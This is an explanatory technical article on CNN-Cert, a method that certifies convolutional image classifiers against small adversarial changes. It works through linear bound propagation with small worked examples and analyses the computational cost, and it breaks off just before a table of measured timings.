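# Linear bound propagation through convolutional, pooling and residual layers in CNN-Cert

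## Certifying a classifier with linear bounds

An image classifier computes one score per class from a picture's pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. Trained neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but a change too small for a person to notice can flip the prediction. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. One can test a network by attacking it, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Robustness certification proves, for one trained network and one picture, that no change below a certain size alters the prediction.

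CNN-Cert is a certification method for convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition. Akhilan Boopathy, Tsui-Wei Weng and Luca Daniel of MIT, and Pin-Yu Chen and Sijia Liu of IBM, introduced it in *CNN-Cert* (2018) and published the final version in July 2019 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The method bounds each layer between two linear functions and chains these together until the output scores have linear bounds in terms of the pixels.

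### What the certificate guarantees

Let the picture be a list of numbers x₀, let f_i(x) be the score of class i, and let c be the predicted class. In the threat model, the attacker knows all the network's weights and can replace x₀ with any x in the l_p ball ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε. This norm measures the size of the change. It is the largest change to any single pixel value for p = ∞, the Euclidean length of the change for p = 2, and the sum of the absolute changes for p = 1.

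The minimum distortion ρ_min is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. A certified radius ρ_cert is a size below ρ_min with a proof that the prediction stays at c throughout the ball of that radius. A successful attack gives an upper bound on ρ_min, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The certificate covers only stability, so a network can be certifiably stable around an image it misclassifies.

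This is the untargeted radius. The targeted radius guarantees only that f_c(x) > f_t(x) in the ball for one rival class t. With ten classes there are nine rivals, and the smallest of the nine targeted radii is an untargeted radius.

### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolution slides a small array of weights, called the filter, across the image. At each position it outputs a weighted sum of the values under the filter, so each output depends only on a small patch of the image. The same weights apply at every position. A channel is a two-dimensional grid of values. A colour image has three channels, and each filter in a layer produces one new channel. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. Padding adds a border, usually of zeros, so that the filter can also be applied at the edge of the image.

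A stack of convolutions is still linear, so networks put a nonlinear activation function between them. The most common is the ReLU, max(y, 0), which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Batch normalization rescales and shifts values using averages gathered during training, which stay constant once training ends. Pooling shrinks a grid by replacing each small window with its maximum or its average. A skip connection adds the input of a group of layers to that group's output, and a residual network is built from such groups.

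### The cost of an exact answer

The best possible certificate would equal ρ_min, which is hard to compute for ReLU networks. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. When the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function. A linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, can then determine in polynomial time whether an l_∞ ball contains an adversarial example with that combination of states. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and even a small network in the CNN-Cert experiments has 8,680 hidden neurons.

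Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their exact solver, Reluplex, avoids many of the case splits in practice. It can still take hours for one data point on a network with 300 hidden neurons, according to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

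The original NP-completeness proof had gaps. Its argument for membership in NP was to guess a violating input and check it, but it didn't show that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, instead guessed the on/off states and used a linear program for the rest. They also repaired the hardness part of the proof and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, with a single input between 0 and 1. These NP-completeness results are about whether a violating input exists. Certification requires showing that none exists, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies that opposite problem as coNP-complete, again at width four.

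Approximating the minimum distortion is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of roughly ln n of the minimum l_1 distortion, where n is the number of neurons. So a fast method can give radii that are always valid, but it cannot guarantee in general that they are close to ρ_min. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes "complete" verifiers, which use a search that is exponential in the worst case, from "incomplete" ones, which replace the problem with a polynomial relaxation. CNN-Cert is incomplete, so when its check fails, the picture may or may not have an adversarial example nearby.

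### The procedure on a small network

A fully connected network is enough to show all the steps. In such a network, each neuron can take input from every neuron in the previous layer. The example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two classes, c and t. A neuron's value is z before the ReLU and a = max(z, 0) after it.

- First hidden layer: z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁
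- Second hidden layer: z₃ = a₁ − a₂ − 1 and z₄ = a₂ + 1
- Scores: f_c = a₄ + 1.25 and f_t = a₃

The input x₀ has coordinates x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. At x₀, f_c is 2.25 and f_t is 0, so the network predicts c. To check whether it still predicts c everywhere in the l_∞ ball of radius ε = 1 around x₀, where x₁ runs from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 1, we bound the margin g = f_c − f_t = a₄ − a₃ + 1.25 from below.

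The first step is to compute the intermediate bounds, which are proven limits l and u on each neuron's value before its ReLU. At x₀ the value of z₁ is 1, and moving both inputs by up to 1 changes it by at most 2, so z₁ lies in [−1, 3]. By the same arithmetic, z₂ lies in [−3, 1]. Both ranges cross zero, so each ReLU could be active or inactive. A ReLU needs no approximation if its input range is entirely positive, where it is the identity, or entirely negative, where it outputs 0.

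For a range that crosses zero, the method replaces the ReLU with a linear relaxation, one line above it and one below. CNN-Cert writes the pair for any activation function σ as

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U), for l ≤ y ≤ u.

The upper line for a ReLU is the chord joining its two endpoints, u/(u − l) · (y − l). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Same-slope bounds, from the earlier method Fast-Lin, use the chord's slope for the lower line too. Adaptive bounds, from its successor CROWN, use slope 1 when u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

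With same-slope bounds the example gives

- 0.75z₁ ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.75(z₁ + 1)
- 0.25z₂ ≤ a₂ ≤ 0.25(z₂ + 3)

The next step is to compute the second layer's intermediate bounds, which depend on the sign of each weight. The upper bound on z₃ = a₁ − a₂ − 1 uses the upper line for a₁, whose weight is positive, and the lower line for a₂, whose weight is negative. Substituting these lines and then the definitions of z₁ and z₂ gives z₃ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25. The right side is 0.75 at x₀ and can grow by at most 1 + 0.5 within the ball, so u = 2.25. Swapping the lines gives z₃ ≥ x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.75 and l = −2.25. Both functions have the same coefficients for x₁ and x₂, which always happens with same-slope bounds and saves computation. The range for z₄ is [0.25, 2], which is entirely positive, so a₄ = z₄ exactly.

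Now the margin. The upper line for a₃ is 0.5(z₃ + 2.25), and a₃ has a negative weight in g, so

g ≥ z₄ − 0.5(z₃ + 2.25) + 1.25 = 1.5a₂ − 0.5a₁ + 1.625.

Backward substitution repeatedly replaces neurons with their bounding lines, from the output down to the input. Its point is to merge a neuron's paths to the output before replacing that neuron. Here, a₂ affects the output through both z₃ and z₄, and these effects add up to a single coefficient of 1.5. That coefficient is positive, so we replace a₂ with its lower line. Replacing a₁ with its upper line then gives g ≥ 1.25 − 0.75x₁.

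What remains is to minimize a linear function over a ball, which has a closed form. If a lower bound on some quantity is A·x + B, its smallest value in the l_p ball of radius ε is

A·x₀ + B − ε‖A‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

An upper bound has the same formula, with its own A and B and a plus sign in place of the minus. The norm q is the dual of p: 1 for p = ∞, 2 for p = 2, and ∞ for p = 1. In the example, A is (−0.75, 0), so the guaranteed margin is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the check fails.

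Certification fails even though the network is safe at this radius, where the smallest true margin in the ball is 0.25, at the corner (2, 1). It fails because the relaxation is too loose. For instance, the line 0.25z₂ lets a₂ drop to −0.75, but a ReLU output is never negative. Adaptive bounds fix this. The range of z₂ is mostly negative, so the lower line for a₂ becomes 0, while the lower line for a₁ becomes z₁. Repeating every step with these lines gives the following.

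| At ε = 1 | Same-slope bounds | Adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Range of z₃ | [−2.25, 2.25] | [−2.5, 2] |
| Range of z₄ | [0.25, 2] | [1, 2] |
| Lower bound on the margin | 1.25 − 0.75x₁ | 1.25 − (x₁ + x₂)/3 |
| Guaranteed margin | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The adaptive version certifies the input. Its bound is also exact here, but that is luck in a network of only four neurons. The lower limit of z₃ in the table gets worse, because choosing the smallest area for each neuron separately does not necessarily give the best bound at the output.

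Bounding the margin directly also tightens the guarantee. Bounding the two scores separately with same-slope lines would give f_c ≥ 1.5 and f_t ≤ 2.25, so the guaranteed margin would be only −0.75, because the worst cases for the two scores occur at different inputs. Weng and colleagues get the direct bound by subtracting row t of the last weight matrix from row c and treating the result as a single output.

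### From a bound to a radius

The guaranteed margin depends on ε both explicitly and through the bounding lines, so holding the lines fixed and solving for the ε at which the margin reaches zero can underestimate the certifiable radius. In the same-slope run above, 1.25 − 0.75x₁ stays positive as long as x₁ moves by less than 0.667, so 0.667 is a valid certified radius. It is smaller than necessary because the lines had to cover a ball of radius 1, and a smaller ball allows tighter lines. At ε = 0.5, the range of z₁ is [0, 2] and that of z₂ is [−2, 0], so the first layer needs no relaxation.

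A and B depend on ε through the intermediate bounds. For this small network, the guaranteed same-slope margin is 1.25 − 2ε + 1/(2ε) between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. Real networks have no usable expression of this kind, so the methods search by bisection. They try a value of ε, recompute every intermediate bound from the first layer upward, and check whether the guaranteed margin is positive. If it is, they raise ε; otherwise they lower it. With same-slope bounds, the example passes at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, fails at 0.9375, and the search converges to about 0.902. With adaptive bounds, it converges to 1.125, which is also ρ_min for this network.

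The code released with the paper, in IBM's *CNN-Cert* repository (read-only since July 2024), runs 15 steps of this search. Halving an interval of length 1 fifteen times leaves an uncertainty of about 0.00003. Stopping early makes the bound somewhat looser, but it is still valid because each ε that passes the check is itself a certificate.

Most of the computing time goes into the intermediate bounds, because the method treats each neuron whose range it needs as the output of a smaller network and runs a separate backward substitution from it to the pixels. For a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives a running time of order mn³ for bounding the last layer alone and order m²n³ when all the earlier layers are included. Each bisection step repeats the full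 computation.

### The methods that CNN-Cert built on

Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, is one of three earlier methods that recur throughout the CNN-Cert experiments. It is the procedure above with same-slope bounds, applied to fully connected ReLU networks. On toy networks small enough for Reluplex, its radii were within a factor of about two to three of the exact minimum distortion.

CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes, which makes the adaptive choice possible. Fast-Lin is a special case of it. CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the bounding lines.

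Dual-LP comes from Wong and Kolter (2017), *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They bound the ReLU from below by two lines, with slopes 0 and 1, and from above by the chord, so bounding the margin becomes one large linear program. Its dual is a companion problem whose values never exceed the original program's minimum, so any feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. The Dual-LP baseline in the CNN-Cert comparisons runs an optimizer to find a good one.

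These methods are closely related. Wong and Kolter avoid the optimizer by fixing the dual variables at u/(u − l), and Weng and colleagues observe that this reproduces Fast-Lin's layer-by-layer bounds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, later fitted all three into one framework. It relaxes each nonlinear layer on its own, then either solves the relaxed problem or bounds it greedily by substitution.

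In 2018, Boopathy and colleagues noted that these methods were written for fully connected layers. A convolution is a linear map, so Fast-Lin and CROWN can treat it as a matrix, but the matrix is mostly zeros and the methods multiply them all. Neither method handled pooling layers or skip connections. This criticism applies less to the dual approach. Wong and Kolter allowed any linear operator as a layer, including convolutions, and trained a convolutional digit classifier with a guaranteed error below 5.8% against l_∞ perturbations of 0.1. Their formulation did not cover max-pooling, though, and Boopathy and colleagues list it among the methods that make no use of convolutional structure. CNN-Cert applies the procedure of this section directly to convolutions, using same-slope ReLU bounds in CNN-Cert-Relu and adaptive ones in CNN-Cert-Ada.

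## A plain convolutional network

The simplest network that CNN-Cert handles is a stack of convolutions with activation functions between them and no pooling, batch normalization or skip connections. Methods for fully connected networks have to treat each convolution as a matrix. For example, TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Conv*, a module in the proof language Lean, flattens the input grid into a list and fills in a matrix entry for every pair of input and output values. CNN-Cert computes the same kind of linear bound without building this matrix.

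### One activation and one convolution

Start with a single block, an activation function followed by a convolution, in one dimension and with one channel. Let y[j] be the value at position j before the activation, W[i] the filter's weight at offset i, and b the bias, a constant that the layer adds to every output. The block computes

z[j] = Σ_i W[i] · σ(y[j + i]) + b.

The argument is the same for images, except that j and i are pairs of coordinates, the sum also runs over the input channels, and each output channel has its own filter and bias.

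Suppose we already have intermediate bounds for every y[j]. As in the fully connected case, they give each neuron its own linear relaxation, which now carries a position:

α_L[j] (y[j] + β_L[j]) ≤ σ(y[j]) ≤ α_U[j] (y[j] + β_U[j]).

To bound z[j] from above, Boopathy and colleagues split the filter by sign. W⁺ keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ does the same for the negative weights. As before, a neuron with a positive weight needs its upper line and one with a negative weight its lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Putting in those lines and collecting terms gives

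z[j] ≤ Σ_i A_U[j, i] · y[j + i] + B_U[j],

with

A_U[j, i] = W⁺[i] α_U[j + i] + W⁻[i] α_L[j + i],

B_U[j] = Σ_i (W⁺[i] α_U[j + i] β_U[j + i] + W⁻[i] α_L[j + i] β_L[j + i]) + b.

For any one weight, only one of the two terms in A_U is nonzero. The last step of the derivation in the paper's appendix omits b from the constant, but the summary table in the main text includes it. The table is right, since the bound would be off by b without it.

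The lower bound has the same formulas with U and L swapped. With same-slope bounds, both coefficient tensors reduce to W[i] α[j + i], but the constants differ. Adaptive bounds generally need both tensors.

### Folding in the preceding convolution

The values y are themselves the outputs of an earlier convolution. Write V for its filter, b′ for its bias and a for its inputs, which are either the activated values of the layer before or, at the bottom of the network, the pixels. Then y[j] = Σ_t V[t] · a[j + t] + b′, and substituting this into the bound gives

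z[j] ≤ Σ_s A′[j, s] · a[j + s] + B′[j],

with

A′[j, s] = Σ A_U[j, i] · V[t] over all i and t with i + t = s,

B′[j] = B_U[j] + b′ Σ_i A_U[j, i].

With several channels, both sums also run over the channels of y, each with its own bias.

The rule for A′ is the rule for multiplying polynomials. For example, if we write the kernel (1, −1) as 1 − X, folding it into another (1, −1) gives (1 − X)² = 1 − 2X + X², which is the kernel (1, −2, 1). Training uses the same rule to send gradients backward through a convolution. *SparseProp* (2023), a paper on faster training, states it for a convolution with stride one and no padding: the gradient at an input position is the sum of the gradients at the outputs that depend on it, each multiplied by the filter weight connecting the two. Replacing the output gradients with the bound's coefficients gives A′.

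This step adds no looseness, because a convolution is linear and the substitution is an equality. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes the backward step through linear layers as exact. All the looseness in the bounds for a plain convolutional network comes from the lines that bound the activation functions.

The new bound also has the same form as the original block: a weighted sum of activated values in a small window, plus a constant, with A′ in place of the filter W. The method can therefore repeat the same steps. It splits A′ into its positive and negative parts, applies the upper and lower lines of the next activation layer down, and combines the result with the next filter. Each round moves the bound down one layer, until it depends only on the input pixels.

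The sign split applies to A′, whose signs need not match those of any filter in the network. The split can also differ between outputs, so the method may use a neuron's upper line when bounding one output and its lower line when bounding the neighbouring one.

Once the bound is written in terms of the input pixels, each output has its own kernel. The closed form for fully connected networks then gives the output's limit over the l_p ball. The sum and the dual norm run only over that kernel's entries, because all other pixels have coefficient zero.

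### A one-dimensional example

Take an input of four pixels, x₁ to x₄, with centre (1, 0, 0, 0) and an l_∞ radius of 0.5. The network applies the filter (1, −1), then a ReLU, then the filter (1, −1) again, with no biases:

- First convolution: y₁ = x₁ − x₂, y₂ = x₂ − x₃, y₃ = x₃ − x₄
- ReLU: a₁, a₂, a₃
- Second convolution: z₁ = a₁ − a₂, z₂ = a₂ − a₃

At the centre, y is (1, 0, 0), and each entry can move by at most 1. So y₁ lies in [0, 2], while y₂ and y₃ lie in [−1, 1]. The first ReLU is therefore the identity. For the other two, the upper line is the chord 0.5(y + 1) and the lower line, with same-slope bounds, is 0.5y.

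For the upper bound on z₁, a₁ has a positive weight and a₂ a negative one, so z₁ ≤ y₁ − 0.5y₂. The coefficients on y are (1, −0.5). Folding in the first filter multiplies 1 − 0.5X by 1 − X and gives the kernel (1, −1.5, 0.5):

z₁ ≤ x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃.

This is 1 at the centre and can rise by 0.5 · (1 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, so the upper limit is 2.5.

For z₂, the neuron a₂ now has a positive weight and needs its upper line, which brings in a constant: z₂ ≤ 0.5(y₂ + 1) − 0.5y₃. Folding in the filter gives

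z₂ ≤ 0.5x₂ − x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 0.5,

with an upper limit of 1.5. The lower bounds have the same kernels but different constants.

| Same-slope bounds | First output, z₁ | Second output, z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel on y | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Kernel on the pixels | (1, −1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −1, 0.5) |
| Constant in the upper bound | 0 | 0.5 |
| Upper limit | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| True maximum | 2 | 1 |
| Constant in the lower bound | −0.5 | −0.5 |
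| Lower limit | −1 | −1.5 |
| True minimum | −1 | −1 |

Both upper limits are too high by 0.5. The limit for z₁ is computed at y₂ = −1, where the line 0.5y₂ gives −0.5 but the real ReLU output is 0. The limit for z₂ has the same error from y₃.

Adaptive bounds give looser limits here because CROWN's area rule breaks a tie in favour of the worse line. On the range [−1, 1], lower lines with slope 0 and slope 1 leave equal areas under the ReLU, and the rule chooses slope 1 in a tie. That gives z₁ the upper kernel (1, −2, 1) and a limit of 3, and z₂ a limit of 2. Slope 0 would have given exactly 2 and 1.

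Plain interval arithmetic would also have been exact. It propagates ranges without tracking how values depend on each other. Here a₁ is in [0, 2] and a₂ is in [0, 1], so z₁ is at most 2. The linear bounds improve on interval arithmetic when two paths from the same pixel partly cancel. That doesn't happen in this network, because pixel x₂ enters z₁ with coefficients of −1 through y₁ and −0.5 through y₂, which have the same sign. If the second filter were (1, 1), the first output would be a₁ + a₂. Its upper bound would be x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 0.5, because the coefficients on x₂ would be −1 and 0.5, which partly cancel. This bound gives a limit of 2.5, compared with 3 for interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 2.

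To see a second round of substitution, go back to the original filters and add another ReLU and another (1, −1), with the single output o = max(z₁, 0) − max(z₂, 0). The table gives the ranges [−1, 2.5] for z₁ and [−1.5, 1.5] for z₂, so the same-slope lines have slopes 2.5/3.5 ≈ 0.714 and 0.5. The upper bound starts as

o ≤ 0.714(z₁ + 1) − 0.5z₂.

Folding in the second convolution turns the kernel (0.714, −0.5) into (0.714, −1.214, 0.5) on a₁, a₂ and a₃. The signs of this merged kernel determine the next set of lines, so a₂ gets its lower line and a₃ its upper line. Attaching them and folding in the first convolution gives

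o ≤ 0.714x₁ − 1.321x₂ + 0.857x₃ − 0.25x₄ + 0.964.

The limit is 3.25, while the true maximum is still 2. One more layer has widened the gap from 0.5 to 1.25.

### What remains of the convolutional structure

Convolutions save work because they are local and because every position shares the same weights. The bounds stay local, but they lose the sharing.

The example shows the loss, since both outputs use the filter (1, −1) but have different kernels on the pixels, (1, −1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1, 0.5). The kernels differ because A[j, i] contains the slope of the neuron at position j + i, and that slope depends on the picture at that position. The bright pixel x₁ raises the range of y₁ to [0, 2] and its slope to 1. On a blank input (0, 0, 0, 0), all three ranges would be [−1, 1], and both outputs would have the kernel (0.5, −1, 0.5).

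*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the blocks of coefficients in such a bound as diagonal for a ReLU layer and kernel-shaped for a convolution. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix scales each column by its own factor. Zeros stay zero, so the nonzero entries stay within the same windows, but entries that were equal no longer are.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, work through the same pattern on a slightly larger network, with seven inputs and two filters of width three around a ReLU. They assume the second filter has no negative weights, so the lower bound uses only lower lines. The coefficients of that bound are products w_t λ_{a+t} v_q, where w and v are the two filters, a is the output position, and λ_{a+t}, the slope of the ReLU at position a + t,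 is the only factor that depends on a. Their software, Scepter, stores a single kernel for all windows in the network's own convolutions, but a separate set of numbers for each window in the bound once the computation has passed through a ReLU.

The "convolutional form" in the CNN-Cert paper is looser than a convolution. Boopathy and colleagues write the bound as A ∗ x + B, with the usual convolution symbol, but their A has an index for the output position as well as one for the offset. It is more exactly a locally connected layer, in which every position has its own small filter.

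CNN-Cert exploits this locality by storing one small kernel per output position and ignoring the pixels outside it. The filter V in the formula for A′ is the network's own shared filter, so in the folding step CNN-Cert keeps a single copy and applies it to every kernel, rather than building a matrix of repeated copies.

One network in the paper's experiments is a small classifier for MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It has three convolutions with five 3-by-3 filters each, followed by a layer that computes the ten scores. The hidden layers have 3,380, 2,880 and 2,420 neurons. The third convolution uses the same 5 · (3 · 3 · 5) = 225 weights at every position. Its coefficient tensor A doesn't share numbers across positions, so it has 45 for each of the 2,420 outputs, or 108,900, and takes much more memory.

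### How the kernels widen

Each folding step makes the kernels wider. A kernel of width w that absorbs a filter of width k gets width w + k − 1, because the offsets add. The activation step doesn't change the width. After m layers with stride one and filters of width k, the kernel on the pixels has width

m(k − 1) + 1.

In the example, this gives 3 for the two-layer network and 4 for the three-layer one. In Singh and colleagues' network, the windows are 3 wide after the ReLU step and 5 wide at the input. The window is the neuron's receptive field, so the bound has entries only for the pixels that could affect the neuron. Some of these entries may be zero, for instance where a ReLU is inactive.

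For images, the number of coefficients in a kernel is the square of its width times the number of channels in the layer it applies to. A neuron in the third hidden layer of the MNIST network starts with 3 · 3 · 5 = 45 coefficients on the second hidden layer. One substitution replaces these with 5 · 5 · 5 = 125 coefficients on the first hidden layer, and another gives 7 · 7 = 49 coefficients on the single-channel input, covering about 6% of the image.

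Deeper networks should lose much of this advantage over matrix methods, mainly because a neuron's kernel on the pixels grows with depth. The deepest plain convolutional network in the paper's MNIST experiments has eight layers, seven of them 3-by-3 convolutions. A neuron in its last hidden layer has a 15-by-15 kernel on the pixels, which covers about 29% of the image.

Locality doesn't make the final scores easier to bound. A fully connected layer is a convolution whose filter covers the entire grid, so it fits the same formulas, but its kernels are as large as the grid from the start. In the four-layer network, the last hidden layer is a 22-by-22 grid, and three folds of a 3-by-3 filter widen the kernel to the full 28-by-28 image. This matters little in practice because there are only ten scores, whereas intermediate bounds must be computed for 8,680 hidden neurons, whose kernels are still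 small.

### Stride and padding

So far, the output at position j has depended on the inputs from position j onward. With stride S and P zeros of padding on each side, it depends instead on the inputs at positions S · j − P + i, where i and j both start at 0. For example, with a filter of width 3, stride 2 and padding 1, output 0 depends on positions −1 (in the padding), 0 and 1, and output 1 depends on positions 1, 2 and 3.

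Boopathy and colleagues handle this by changing only the index. The slope that goes with W[i] is now the one at position S · j − P + i, so

A_U[j, i] = W⁺[i] α_U[S · j − P + i] + W⁻[i] α_L[S · j − P + i],

and the constant changes in the same way. In two dimensions, S and P are pairs, one number per direction.

Folding then has to combine two strides and two paddings. Suppose the bound so far has kernels of width w that step across the grid of y with stride S and padding P, and the convolution that produced y has width k, stride S′ and padding P′. Substituting one set of positions into the other shows that the new kernels have

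- stride S′ · S
- padding S′ · P + P′
- width S′ · (w − 1) + k

The coefficient at offset s is now the sum of the products A_U[j, i] · V[t] for which S′ · i + t = s. When both strides are one, the width is w + k − 1, as before.

A stride above one makes the kernels widen faster. Three 3-wide filters give a final width of 7 with stride one, while with stride two the widths are 3, 7 and 15. But the grids also shrink, so there are fewer kernels to compute. TorchLean computes the number of output positions along one side as (input size + 2 · padding − k)/stride + 1, rounding the division down. For a 28-by-28 picture and three unpadded stride-two layers with 3-wide filters, the grids are 13, 6 and 2 positions wide, so the third layer has only four positions per channel.

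Padding zeros are added to the convolution's input grid after the activation function is applied, so a padded position always contributes exactly 0. Its slope and constant in the bound should therefore both be 0. With the sigmoid, treating the position as a neuron whose value before the activation is 0 would be wrong, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5.

These zeros have to be in place before the next fold. Consider two convolutions in a row with the filter (1, 1, 1), padding 1 and no activation or bias. Away from the border, they combine into the kernel (1, 2, 3, 2, 1). Applying that kernel at the edge and cutting off the overhang would give 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ for the first output. The correct value is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, because the position just outside the middle grid holds a 0, while the combined kernel includes the value the first convolution would have produced there. Padding therefore makes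 kernels near the border differ from the others even in a network with no activation functions.

### Tanh, sigmoid and arctan

The derivation also applies to activation functions σ other than ReLU. The block uses only the four numbers α_L, β_L, α_U and β_U for each neuron, so supporting another activation function means finding two lines that enclose it over a given range.

Zhang and colleagues give one method for tanh, the sigmoid and arctan, because all three are S-shaped, curving upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. The method depends on where the range [l, u] lies.

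- If the range is entirely positive, the upper line is a tangent at any point in the range, and the lower line is the chord between the endpoints.
- If it is entirely negative, the roles swap. The chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.
- If it crosses zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint of the curve and touches it at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

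In the crossing case there is no formula for d, so the method finds it by binary search. If the tangent point would fall outside the range, the method uses the chord instead of the tangent line.

We can replace the ReLU in the one-dimensional example with tanh. For y₂, with range [−1, 1], the upper line touches the curve at about d = 0.458 and is 0.816y₂ + 0.055. By symmetry, the lower line is 0.816y₂ − 0.055. For y₁, with range [0, 2], the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, 0.420y₁ + 0.342. The same calculation as before then gives an upper bound on the first output of 0.420y₁ − 0.816y₂ + 0.396. Its kernel on the pixels is (0.420, −1.236, 0.816), and it limits the output to about 2.05. The true maximum is about 1.73.

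Unlike the ReLU, tanh is curved everywhere, so almost every neuron adds some error, even one whose range stays on one side of zero. The upper and lower lines also usually have different slopes, so the method needs separate coefficient tensors for the two bounds, as it does for adaptive ReLU bounds.

Far from zero, these functions are nearly flat, so α is close to 0 and β, which has α in its denominator, becomes huge. To avoid numerical problems in such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend computing the product αβ directly as σ(d) − αd. The constant B uses β only in this product, so the formulas for the block stay the same.

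CNN-Cert uses this framework with somewhat tighter lines than CROWN for the three smooth functions. In Boopathy and colleagues' released code, a single argument sets the activation to relu, ada, tanh, sigmoid or arctan, where ada selects the adaptive ReLU bounds. The example command for CNN-Cert-Ada in the repository's instructions passes relu by mistake, so anyone who copies it will run the same-slope version. Other activation functions would need only their own pair of lines, and Zhang and colleagues name leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus as easy additions.

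## The same networks unrolled into matrices

Fast-Lin and CROWN can certify a plain convolutional network once a script has turned every convolution into a matrix, with one row per output neuron and one column per input neuron. Boopathy and colleagues include such a script in their repository. With the same bounding lines, the unrolled network gets the same certified radius, apart from small implementation differences, so the choice between the two forms depends on how much computation each requires.

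In the four-layer MNIST network, the matrix for the second convolution has 2,880 rows and 3,380 columns, or 9.7 million entries. Each row has only 45 nonzero entries, so 98.7% of the matrix is zeros. Dense unrolling multiplies every entry, including the zeros, while sparse unrolling stores and multiplies only the nonzero entries.

### The cost of dense unrolling

The formulas below are for an r-by-r input and m convolutional layers, each with n filters of size k by k and stride one. They leave out the slight shrinking of the grids from layer to layer. O(...) describes how a quantity grows, without constant factors.

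*Certified but Private* (2026) attributes CROWN's O(m²N³) running time, for a fully connected network with m layers of N neurons each, to two nested loops over the layers. The inner loop runs about m²/2 steps in total, and each step multiplies two N-by-N matrices, which takes N³ multiplications. Attaching the activation lines adds only about N² operations per step.

An unrolled convolutional layer has r² positions with n channels each, so N = r²n. Putting this into the formula gives

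O(m²(r²n)³) = O(r⁶m²n³),

which is the dense cost that Boopathy and colleagues state. Doubling the side of the image multiplies it by 64.

The matrices also take a lot of memory. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives CROWN's memory use as the product of two layer widths, because the coefficient matrix needs an entry for every pair of neurons, one from each layer. With 20 filters per layer instead of 5, the four-layer MNIST network needs a matrix of 156 million entries between its first two hidden layers.

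### The cost of keeping the kernels

For CNN-Cert on the same kind of network, Boopathy and colleagues give a cost of

O(r²m⁶k⁴n³).

They state this without a derivation, and the obvious way of counting gives a smaller power of m.

After s folds, a neuron's kernel is at most about sk wide, so it has roughly (sk)²n coefficients. Folding in the next filter multiplies each coefficient by k²n filter weights, which takes s²k⁴n² multiplications. Adding up the folds from a neuron in layer d down to the pixels gives a multiple of d³. Each layer has r²n neurons, and adding up the layers raises the power of depth to four, for a total of O(r²m⁴k⁴n³).

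The published m⁶ appears if each fold instead loops over two full-width kernels. For every entry of the wider kernel, the program would run through every entry of the old one, including the many pairs that the small filter doesn't connect. A fold then takes about (sk)⁴n² operations per neuron, and the two sums turn s⁴ into m⁶. This explanation is inferred from the formula, which may be based on such a loop or may simply be a generous upper bound.

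The reconstruction does explain how the published cost relates to the dense one. A dense matrix product runs over three grids of r² positions: the neurons being bounded, the layer the bound currently refers to, and the layer below. Looping over two full-width kernels replaces the last two grids with windows about mk wide. So r⁶ becomes r²(mk)⁴, and the predicted advantage over dense unrolling is

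(r/(mk))⁴.

For MNIST, with r = 28 and k = 3, this is about 30 at four layers and 1.9 at eight. The narrower count, which covers only loops over the k-by-k filter, would give r⁴/(m²k⁴), or about 470 at four layers and 120 at eight.

### Measured times against dense matrices

Boopathy and colleagues ran their tests on a server with an AMD Zen CPU. They wrote CNN-Cert in Python with numpy, a library for array arithmetic, and numba, which compiles Python loops into machine code. For most networks, they averaged the time over ten random test images, each with a random target class. They also wrote a sparse version of Fast-Lin as a second baseline.

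The table covers their MNIST networks with five filters per layer, under l_2 perturbations. The CNN-Cert times are for the adaptive version. A speed-up is the baseline's time divided by CNN-Cert's.

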